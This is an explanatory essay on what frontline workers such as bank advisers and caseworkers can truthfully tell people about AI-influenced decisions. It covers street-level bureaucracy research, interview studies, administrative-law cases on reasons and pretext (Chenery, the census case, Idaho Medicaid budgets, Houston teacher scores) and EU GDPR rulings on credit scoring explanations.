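# What frontline workers can truthfully tell people about decisions influenced by AI

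## The worker between the AI system and the person affected

A bank adviser asks a loan applicant about income, debts and past borrowing and types the answers into a lending program, and the screen shows a refusal. The adviser did not make this decision and may not know how the program reached it, but the customer will ask the adviser about it.

Frontline workers, such as caseworkers, police officers, nurses and call-centre staff, deal directly with the people a decision affects, in a public body or a company. They may have to explain AI-influenced decisions, meaning decisions that an AI system made, recommended or supplied information for. A worker may explain such a decision from what she knows, or she may fill a gap with something plausible, and the two sound alike to the person affected. Which of these she does depends a good deal on where the organisation has placed her and what information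 it lets her see.

### Street-level bureaucrats, in public offices and in banks

Political scientists have long studied this kind of work in government. Hupe and Buffat (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the subject, trace the term "street-level bureaucracy" to a 1971 article and a 1980 book by Michael Lipsky. In Lipsky's broad sense, every teacher, police officer and social worker in a public agency is a street-level bureaucrat. In the narrow sense, which he said he had originally intended, the term covers public employees who deal with citizens in their work and have discretion, meaning room for their own judgement in using their authority. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, a study of Danish caseworkers, add from Lipsky that these workers' decisions can greatly affect people's lives. Lipsky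 argued that their choices and routines in effect become the policy, because what citizens receive depends on what the workers do.

Lipsky wrote about public employees, but Sager, Thomann and colleagues (2014), in *Street-Level Bureaucrats and New Modes of Governance*, argue that "bureaucrat" should refer to a function, not an employer. They studied the Swiss regulation of veterinary drugs. Private vets visit farms twice a year and check the farmers' drug records, while official inspectors were due on a farm only once in ten years. The vets therefore do most of the state's checking, and the farmers they check are their paying customers. *Serving Many Masters* (2017), a study of Swiss food safety inspectors, reports that inspectors working for profit can have particular trouble reconciling the rules with market incentives and client demands.

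Friedline, Oh and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to banks in *Exclusion and Marginalization in Financial Services*. They interviewed 36 frontline employees and found shared stories about which customers deserve responsible banking that favoured wealthier and white customers.

The vet's job is very different from the bank adviser's, though, because the vet enforces a public regulation and the adviser applies a company's own lending rules. Both represent an organisation when they meet someone whose prospects depend on it, but the adviser may not have the same discretion. Friedline's bankers evidently had some discretion in how they treated people, but an adviser looking at a refusal on a screen may have none over the decision itself. Lipsky's theory concerns workers who shape policy by exercising judgement, and AI can remove that judgement while still leaving them to talk to the people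 affected.

### Three positions AI can take

How much judgement is left to the worker varies between workplaces. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States: six in healthcare, five in finance, and five in a mixed group they call management, where software scheduled shifts, screened job applicants or otherwise steered the work. Each interview took about 90 minutes at the workplace, where the workers demonstrated the system they used. For each system, the researchers asked who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it to others and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. They identified three positions, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager.

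When AI acts as an assistant, it supports a decision that the worker makes. A radiologist's software marks a possible abnormality on a scan, and the radiologist judges the scan and is responsible for the diagnosis. Caseworkers seem to favour this arrangement. Flügge and colleagues presented a workshop of Danish caseworkers with a fictional unemployed client and asked what an algorithm should be allowed to do. Of 21 caseworkers, 20 voted to let it advise on whether the client should begin with a "soft start" internship, and none voted to let it decide. But 9 of 23 voted to let it decide whether to request medical records, a step many saw as close to routine. The votes were about an imagined system, and in later interviews caseworkers pointed out that even requesting records can damage a client's trust if it happens at the wrong moment.

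As an arbiter, the AI decides and the worker reports the result. All five finance workers were in this position.

When the AI acts as a manager, it sets a default, and anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so. A recruiting director told the researchers that the software's recommendation was the starting point and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. On paper this can look like the radiologist's situation, since in both cases a program recommends and a person signs. But overruling the software is ordinary professional practice for the radiologist, while for the recruiter it is unusual and has to be defended. So "the software only makes a recommendation" can be formally correct in both workplaces and still mislead a rejected job applicant.

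The scheme's weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that each position corresponds almost exactly to one industry in their sample, so lending might differ from medicine for reasons unrelated to the AI's position. German consumer lending offers a partial check, because the position varies within that one industry. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of them employees of lending institutions, describes a traffic-light system. Green means that front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should reject it. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the program. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from HIIG, the same Berlin research institute, adds that front-desk staff have no authority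 to decide where the signal is clear, apart from exceptional cases that staff process by hand. Front-desk staff may therefore be able to say "the system decided" truthfully to some customers but not to others.

### What the finance workers could see

The American finance workers were bankers, a loan officer and two branch managers. *The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), an earlier paper on the same 16 people, describes the finance workers' routine. The worker collects the customer's financial details, enters them, and receives a definite decision with few or no warnings about risk. A warning may read "multiple high-risk factors" without naming the factors. The loan officer said he got "no" or "refer with caution" and found it hard to teach clients anything from that. He recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and all he could do was say sorry. Two of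 the bankers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical problem or a natural disaster. In their professional judgement these circumstances mattered, but they had little means of recording them in the system.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the resulting gap, in which the power to decide has moved to the AI but the worker must still answer for the decision. One banker said that when the system turns customers down, they ask her why rather than asking the system.

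This is good evidence of what the job is like but much weaker evidence about the systems. The researchers spoke to only five people, none of them customers, designers or senior managers. The loan officer's two friends may have differed in some entry on a credit record that he never saw, or the program may have treated similar cases differently. He had no way to tell which, so he could truthfully say only that he did not know.

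In the design session that followed, the finance workers sketched what they would have liked instead. The loan officer wanted to change an input and see whether a different figure would raise the loan amount. He also wanted measures he used every day, such as the ratio of debt to income. Much of this concerns the customer's next application. Advice on what to change is useful, but it does not necessarily explain what led to the refusal.

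The same gap exists outside banking. For *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026), Sohn, Kwak and colleagues interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service in which several passengers share a vehicle and AI sets the route. Passengers ask about detours, but the drivers have little training in the system's logic and little access to it. One driver explained that the route had changed because another passenger had joined, which drivers can observe. Another told passengers that the route was the most efficient one overall, which may well have been true, but he couldn't check it. Drivers also had a motive to offer some explanation, because passengers could come to distrust them if they gave none or an unconvincing one, and passenger ratings counted in their evaluations. Sohn and colleagues expect the same of bank staff who announce automated refusals. This is an extrapolation from one service,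 though it fits what is known of loan advisers who make up reasons.

### Five questions a person may ask

"Why was I turned down?" bundles together several questions, and different people in the organisation hold the answers. It helps to separate them:

1. Was AI used, and for what?
2. What data about me did it use?
3. What was its output, and how much did that count?
4. Why did it produce that output?
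5. Why is that a fair rule?

Front-desk staff sometimes cannot answer even the question that looks easiest, whether the bank used AI, though the people who bought or built the system can. Züger and colleagues found that employees who worked with the German credit programs every day called them AI, while managers explained that the programs followed fixed if-then rules and involved no machine learning, the technique by which software derives its own patterns from past cases. An adviser who blames "the AI" could therefore be sincerely mistaken, or she could be right, since Lee and colleagues count rule-based software as AI in their study. She can more safely say that a program compared the application with the bank's criteria and recommended a refusal.

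Knowledge of the data is split between organisations. The adviser knows what she typed in, and the bank's IT staff can find out which fields the program uses, including the history of the customer's account. But a large part of the result comes from an outside score, in Germany usually from the credit bureau Schufa. The bureau knows what went into that score, which draws on information from third parties such as phone companies. The adviser may know better than anyone else what was left out. A German business adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment would easily cover the wait, but the form had no place for it, so the program treated him as having no income. Whoever took his application knows that the payment was left out.

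Frontline workers can often see the AI system's output, as a score or a coloured light, but it is harder to establish how much it counted. The people who designed the procedure can say that a red light normally settles the matter. With a yellow light, only the analyst could say whether she examined the case afresh or relied on the score, and even her account may be unreliable. A credit risk expert insisted to Züger and colleagues that the rating is one factor and that people make the decision. People's decisions can also work against a customer. One adviser thought everything in an application looked fine, but a colleague in the credit department objected that the bank had once had a default in that line of business. It would have been false to tell this customer that the computer refused.

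Why the program produced its output is a technical question. If it follows written rules, IT staff can in principle trace which rule applied. If it learned patterns from data, there may be no rule to look up, and staff would need separate explanation software, which has its own limits. If the bureau's score decided the outcome, the bank may be able to report only that the score was low. Frontline staff usually have the least access to this answer. Denmark introduced a program that predicts who will stay unemployed for long, and Flügge and colleagues observed caseworkers struggling to understand the prediction. Its value was unclear to both the caseworkers and the unemployed people.

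Questions about whether a rule is fair are for whoever set it. In the German banks, management wrote the lending criteria, taking into account interest rates, legal limits and the bank's own economic aims, and IT staff then built them into the program. An adviser can explain a rule's purpose if somebody has told her what it is. She can also tell the customer that she did not write the rule and say who did.

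No one in this chain has all five answers. HIIG reports that neither individuals nor institutions have a complete overview of the process. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee all of it and keep the others informed.

### Cause, reason and justification

A worker with access to all these people could still give a wrong answer, because "why" can refer to a cause, a reason or a justification. A cause is whatever made the outcome happen. A reason, here, is a consideration that somebody acted on. A justification is a consideration that would make the decision acceptable, whether or not anybody acted on it.

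Suppose the program refuses the man with the severance payment. The cause is that his income field held a zero and the program rejects applicants below a certain income. The reason is that the managers who set that minimum believed people without an income often fail to repay. The program had no beliefs about him. Now suppose his file also shows several missed card payments, which would have been enough for a refusal under the bank's policy. The missed payments are a justification, but nobody relied on them, and the program had already rejected him on income.

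Züger and colleagues make a similar distinction between "determinants", such as income or repayment history, which feed directly into the result, and "influencing factors", such as the bonus scheme, which affect it indirectly. An analyst whose pay depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose pay depends on lending volume, so the scheme can contribute to a refusal without appearing in anyone's reasons for it.

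In the example, the actual reason for the decision is the missing income. Meeting a legal duty to explain often depends on whether the person hears the actual reason or a substitute. The adviser might want a more presentable reason than an empty field and tell the man that his missed card payments were the problem. He did miss the payments, and the policy allows a refusal on that basis, but the statement is a false answer to his question. He could spend a year repairing his card record when he needed someone to process the application by hand.

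## What administrative law counts as a reason

If a benefits office had turned down the man with the severance payment and given his missed card payments as the reason, he could have asked a court to set the refusal aside. Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers, and its judges have long dealt with officials who give a good reason in place of the real one. They developed most of their rules for human decision-makers, but the rules carry over fairly well to decisions that start with a score. The one large gap is that courts rarely find out whether a plausible reason was the real one.

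### Why officials must give reasons

An official who must write down her reasons needs to have some, and writing them out may show her that they are poor. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, that a reason also commits the person who gives it, because it is more general than the decision it supports. A housing officer who refuses a grant because the applicant owns a second home has in effect committed herself to refusing the next applicant who owns one. Reasons also give a court something to check, and they let the applicant answer, perhaps by showing that she sold the second home last year. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of American administrative law, argued that an authority that gives no reasons fails to respect people, because it treats them as objects and not as people who can reason.

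In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case about teachers' jobs, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas quoted earlier Supreme Court opinions on two aims of fair procedure, preventing mistakes and leaving people feeling that the government has dealt with them fairly. A plausible reason invented by a caseworker may well leave an applicant feeling fairly treated, but it does nothing to prevent mistakes, because it gives the court the wrong reason to review and the applicant the wrong problem to fix.

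English judges have never recognised a general duty to give reasons, but in *Doody* (1993) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the Home Secretary had to tell a life-sentence prisoner what minimum term the judges had recommended and why, and to give his reasons if he chose a different one. Without this information, the prisoner could not tell whether there was a mistake to challenge. The right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes an obligation to give reasons, but it applies to the EU's own institutions, not national authorities.

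In *Baker* (1999) the Supreme Court of Canada required written reasons for some decisions of great importance to the person affected. Mavis Baker, a mother of Canadian-born children, had been refused permission to apply to stay without first leaving the country. The refusal letter gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for them, the immigration department sent a junior officer's notes, which the Court treated as the reasons. The notes contained hostile remarks about her mental illness and the number of her children, and the Court set the refusal aside. A formal explanation written afterwards would probably have left those remarks out, so the frontline worker's notes were better evidence of how the decision was made.

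### Reasons that came with the decision

The leading American case on timing involved managers of a utility holding company who bought some of its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. It still refused to let them convert this stock into shares of the new company, as other holders could, because it believed the courts' rules on trustees forbade such purchases.

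In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the courts had no rule like the one the SEC had based its order on. By then the SEC had a better argument, that its own experience of reorganisations justified strictness towards managers. The Court would not uphold the order on that basis, because the SEC had not relied on it at the time. Congress had given that judgement to the SEC, so judges could not make it for the SEC. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts are more lenient with Congress and lower courts. They regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and affirm lower-court decisions that gave the wrong reasons.

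After the managers won, the SEC reconsidered the matter, revised its reasoning and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The rule therefore allows an agency to find a better reason for its decision, but not to present that reason as the original one.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied this to a far larger group. About 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children had temporary protection from deportation under a programme called DACA. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended the programme on the ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after a court had found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision with three reasons, only the first of which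 was that the programme was unlawful. The Court refused to consider the other two. Nielsen could have made a new decision for new reasons, following whatever procedure that required, but because she left Duke's decision in place, she could only explain Duke's reason more fully. That reason did not justify everything Duke had done, so the Court set the decision aside.

English and Canadian courts take a similar approach. In *Ermakov* (1995), a London council gave a homeless man one reason in its decision letter, then gave the court a different one in a housing officer's sworn statement. The Court of Appeal held that an authority may clarify its reasons later, and in exceptional cases correct them, but may not replace them. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to begin with the reasons the official gave and not to write better ones themselves.

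Under these cases, a caseworker who is asked about a decision weeks later may explain the original reason in more detail. If she finds a better reason in the file, she can't present it as the explanation, but her office may reopen the case and decide it again.

### Genuine reasons, and how a false one passes

A false reason can satisfy the rule on timing if it is given when the decision is made. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said at the time that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. That would have been an acceptable reason, and the Court found that the evidence before him supported his choice.

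The internal documents did not support this account. Ross had begun working towards the citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director approached two other offices, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, before Commerce turned to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers. Those lawyers showed interest only after Ross had personally contacted the attorney general. Five of the nine justices concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back, but they did not hold that the question itself was unlawful.

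Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He predicted endless disputes about motive, since opponents can accuse almost any official of pretext. The majority partly addressed this worry by saying that courts may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. It intervened here because the only stated reason did not explain the decision.

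That concession matters for AI-influenced decisions. Suppose a caseworker cuts off a benefit because of both a risk score and two missed appointments, but mentions only the appointments. Her reason is genuine but incomplete. A court applying the majority's approach might well accept it, and the claimant would never learn about the score.

The larger difficulty is finding out an official's actual reasons. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he reached a decision on stockyard fees. The Supreme Court said this should not have happened, and compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned this way about a judgment. American courts still judge an agency's explanation against the official record, and examine officials' thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith. The census challengers could make that showing because the parties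 had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. The Court said that reviewing so extensive a record is and should be rare.

Someone who has lost a care allowance will have only a letter and a thin file to go on. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) observes that even courts that review the substance of a decision often ask whether it was plausible, not whether it was correct. A false reason that fits the file will usually pass that test.

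### Reasons specific enough to answer

A genuine reason can still be useless to the person who receives it. American courts deal with this mainly through due process, the constitutional guarantee that government will not take away life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. Benefits a person already receives can count as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that before officials end a person's welfare payments, they must send a notice detailing the reasons and let the recipient reply in person and confront opposing witnesses. The decision-maker must then state her reasons and the evidence she relied on.

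*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, made the amount of procedure required depend on three factors: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much an additional safeguard would help; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Judges weigh the first two against the third. George Eldridge lost because the Court decided that a full hearing after his payments had stopped was enough. A claimant who wants a better explanation therefore has to show that it would help catch errors, and a program's error rate can affect how much its users must explain.

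### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, supports about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. Each year an assessor working for a contractor visits the participant and a relative or guardian, ticks boxes about needs such as feeding and mobility, and types the answers into a form. Software, not the assessor, then sets a budget. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described how the software started one plaintiff's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total that it exported into a notice.

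In 2011 the state sent notices of lower budgets. According to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the participants, the state health department called the reasons for the cuts trade secrets. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the department later offered the plaintiffs the information if they promised to keep it confidential, and that the plaintiffs refused.

The notices came with copies of the assessment and the calculation, but a participant could read all the figures and still not know why the total had fallen. In 2014 Judge Lynn Winmill rejected the department's second notice. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes his ruling that participants learned only that several factors "may have affected" their budgets, not which combination had. His ruling made it a constitutional requirement to give the actual ground for a cut, not just possible causes. In 2015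 a federal appeals court upheld his ruling on the first notice.

By 2016 the department had drafted a third notice, on which the assessor could tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change since the previous year. Winmill accepted this when the assessor had seen for herself that someone now dressed without help. But assessors often relied on documents or other people's accounts, and the participant would then not know why the assessor thought he had improved. Winmill rejected this notice too and sketched a version in which an assessor who ticked "verified" had to write down how. His version depended on the frontline worker, because only she knew what she had relied on.

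Winmill also examined the program itself. The department had started with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733 to build it. Its own staff estimated that 10 to 15 percent of participants received an inadequate budget. Before the department abolished human reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. People with bad budgets were presumably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so that figure is a poor guide to the average budget, but it does suggest that human review caught real errors.

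The remaining appeal procedure was no substitute. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and did not explain their refusals. Participants could look at the booklet containing the assessor's scores but could not use it at a hearing, because its publisher was worried about its copyright. Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors. The scores largely determined the budget, a few points could be worth thousands of dollars, and assessors copied the scores by hand from page to page. He weighed this against the publisher's possible loss, which a court order restricting disclosure could limit, and ordered access.

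He also told the department to define "health and safety", make sure each participant had a suitable person to help with an appeal, and improve and test the program. In a partial settlement, the state agreed that participants and the public could inspect its budget methods. Both sides later settled the remaining class claims and set a goal of replacing the program within two years.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare in contempt because it still had no replacement tool more than eight years after the judge approved the settlement. The department had chosen a new tool, but the publisher would not release its manual. A magistrate judge, in a ruling that the ACLU of Idaho quotes, found that keeping the manual from people throughout their appeals "defies logic", and the publisher then stopped working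 with the state. In September 2025 Idaho was still choosing a tool, according to an ACLU of Idaho notice, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In the meantime, the department's *About the KW Lawsuit* says participants' budgets will stay at the highest level they have had since July 2011. The courts could protect people from unexplained cuts, but they had not got the state to adopt a tool whose results it could explain.

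### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district made decisions about teachers using scores that it could not itself explain. From 2011 to 2015 it rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret from both the teachers and the district. For some of those years, the rating made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district added low scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract and set a target of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

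The district argued that a general account of the method, a guide to reading the report, and a list of the students who counted towards their score gave teachers enough information. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared this with an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. The controllers knew how the laboratory worked in general and could even question its director, but they could not have their own samples retested. Teachers were in the same position, since the district admitted that they could not reproduce their scores. An expert with much greater access to the code had also tried and failed.

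The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might alter every other teacher's score. The magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind everyone's scores.

The district also maintained that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer was free to disregard. Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. He looked at targets, policies and dismissal letters to see how much the score counted, which he could do without knowing what anyone was thinking. His reasoning bears on the familiar assurance that "the software only makes a recommendation".

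He let the teachers go to trial only on their claim that the procedure was unfair, and dismissed the rest. He rejected the claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, holding that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. He also rejected the vagueness claim, noting that teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. He let the company keep its algorithms secret, reasoning that the remedy for a policy built on secret algorithms is to overturn the policy.

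The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers had no way to test or challenge the scores independently, according to the AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union. The local union's president said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the standard.

### Three things a caseworker might say

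"The system scored you high risk" may be true. It meets the timing requirement if the office gave the score as its ground when it decided, and it is genuine if the score settled the matter. But the claimant can't answer it, because she does not know which facts produced the score or whether they are about her. The Houston ruling suggests that a leaflet about how scoring works would not fix this when her job or benefit depends on the result. Better wording would not help the caseworker if her own office cannot see inside the system. How much the score counted also matters. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 criminal case, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to use a secret risk score in sentencing as one factor that did not determine the outcome.

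"You did not meet the criteria" is weaker. It only repeats the refusal in other words, so it can hardly be false but tells the claimant almost nothing. The Idaho notices were far more detailed and still failed. The caseworker can often fix the statement easily by saying which criterion the claimant did not meet and why, for instance that the office's records show no proof of address. But if the criterion was a minimum score, this only produces the first statement again.

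A written rationale is the hardest of the three to judge, because a genuine reason and an after-the-fact one can look the same on paper. Suppose a score arrives on Monday, the caseworker writes two paragraphs about the claimant's work history on Tuesday, and the office issues its refusal on Wednesday. Lawyers date the decision to Wednesday, so they would not call the rationale after-the-fact, and the rule from *Chenery* and *Regents* does not apply. The rationale is a genuine reason if the caseworker read the file afresh and the work history persuaded her. But if she would have refused anyone with that score, the real decision came on Monday, and the two paragraphs are an after-the-fact reason even though she wrote them before the refusal was issued.

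The Houston teachers made a similar allegation, that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom teaching with the test-based scores. If so, a rating that looked like independent human judgement would only have repeated the score. The district denied having such a policy. Smith found a real dispute of fact but dismissed the claim on other grounds without resolving it.

Judges have so far shown little interest in asking how far an official's reasons are their own when AI has influenced a decision. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a visa applicant complained to Canada's Federal Court that immigration staff had used a program called Chinook. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input. Since a visa officer had made the decision, he asked only whether it was reasonable in light of the record, as *Vavilov* requires. That is a defensible way to review an outcome,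 but it leaves open how far the officer relied on the software for the reasons.

The same problem arises if an official asks a language model to draft her reasons from the file. The draft may be fluent and consistent with the record whether or not it describes why she decided as she did. The problem is unlikely to stay rare, at least in the United States, where Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them classed as high-impact. Time-stamped records of when a score arrived and when someone started writing the reasons could help a court here, as the internal documents did in the census case, if the agency keeps them and the claimant can get them.

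### Whom these duties bind

These duties fall only on public bodies, so what the bank adviser or her bank must tell a customer about a refusal depends on statutes about credit, data protection and AI. The duties of public bodies also have limits. A person who invokes due process over money or a job must show a protected interest, and the Houston opinion mentions a Tennessee court which held that teachers had none in their bonuses. An applicant who has never received a benefit may also be in a weaker position than someone who is losing one, although Winmill's class included both applicants and people already in the programme.

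The duty to give reasons mostly belongs to the public body, not the clerk. The Idaho plaintiffs sued the department and its senior officials, and the judge ordered the department to change its procedures. He gave no orders to the assessors, even though his model notice would have worked only if they honestly recorded what they had relied on. A court reviewing a decision reads the notice and the file, and a reason that a caseworker invents at the counter will probably appear in neither.

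## What the law on automated decisions requires people to be told

A borrower refused by a bank has some specific rights to information, although the bank does not owe its customers reasons in the way a public body owes them to claimants. In the European Union these rights come mainly from data protection law, which binds public bodies as well as companies, and in the United States they come mainly from credit law. The EU's AI Act adds a further right, but nobody can use it in practice yet. The organisation that has the duty under these laws is not always the one whose employee is dealing with the customer.

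### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

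Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR also require organisations to tell people that they make these decisions, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Most do so in a privacy notice, which customers receive before any decision is made. After a refusal, a customer can ask for the same information under Article 15(1)(h). The "controller", the organisation that determines why and how the data are processed, must answer, normally within a month.

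The preamble mentions an explanation of an individual decision, but none of these articles does, and lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

### When a score counts as the decision

A person can use these rights only against whoever made the automated decision, and for credit scores it was long unclear who that was. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from Schufa, the German credit bureau. She asked Schufa for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business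 customers made the decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw that, under this argument, Schufa would owe the woman no explanation because only the lender took a decision. The lender would owe her one but could not provide it, since it did not have the information.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The National Law Review, an American legal news site, reports that the court thereby rejected Schufa's view that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

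Whether a bank "draws strongly" on a bureau score is a matter of degree. In German banks' traffic-light programs, the bank surely draws strongly on the score if a low score alone turns the light red and front-desk staff must then refuse the customer. It may not if the light is yellow and an analyst works through further criteria. The customer can't tell whether Schufa owes her an explanation without knowing how much the bank relied on the score, and only the bank knows that.

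The adviser can at least describe correctly what a score is. Schufa assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group has. If that is what the score means, the adviser can truthfully say that the bureau's statistics put the customer in a group with more missed payments, but not that the bureau found her unreliable.

### The ten-euro phone contract

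A court case made it clearer in February 2025 what a controller has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The refusal followed an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, and the operator's reason was that her credit standing was insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog.

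CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had already told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found this inadequate because CK still could not understand how the company had arrived at her score. Even if the statement was true, she could not tell from it which value the company had given to each item or whether any item had counted against her.

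She then asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling. The council refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing further since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. His list was demanding:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
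- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers

The list of other scores was meant to let CK check the company's account. The Vienna court thought no one could verify that account without the list, and asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

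The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's approach. It considered the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22. People cannot sensibly give their point of view on a decision, or contest it, if they do not understand it. The controller must therefore describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that they can see which of their data it used and how. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court also held that a detailed description of every step is not enough.

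The court suggested instead a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might have learned that the company would have passed her if she had lived longer at her address. Accounts of the judgment differ on how firm this suggestion is. The blog post treats it as part of what the controller must explain. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm advising companies, says such an explanation may be sufficient. The press release says only that it could be appropriate, which suggests controllers have some choice of method.

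The words "actually applied" matter more than the choice of method because they require the controller to explain the process that produced the score. A plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. But CK would still be unable to check the explanation herself. The Houston judge considered it a serious defect that teachers could not reproduce their scores. Under the CJEU's approach, a person should understand the result well enough to challenge it, and an authority or a court would do any checking of the calculation.

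An employee in the phone shop could not have supplied any of this. She could have told CK that the operator refused because of Dun & Bradstreet's assessment, corrected anything the shop had entered wrongly, and explained that CK could ask the agency which data it had used.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally ruled out access to personal data where access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that believes explaining an automated decision would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

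Genuine secrets have legal protections. The staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, and an EU directive allows courts to limit who sees confidential documents. The Idaho judge placed similar limits on the assessment booklet, whereas the Houston judge left the algorithms secret.

The blog post describes the ruling as a welcome first step but points out that consumers still cannot directly obtain the weighting of factors. Arthur Cox advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in advance, in the hope of never having to disclose technical details. That is reasonable advice and will probably help most customers. But the company writes the explanation, and a customer who finds it convincing has no reason to ask an authority to check it. CK's case shows how long the alternative can take, even over a contract worth 120 euros a year. More than five years passed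 between the first court ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

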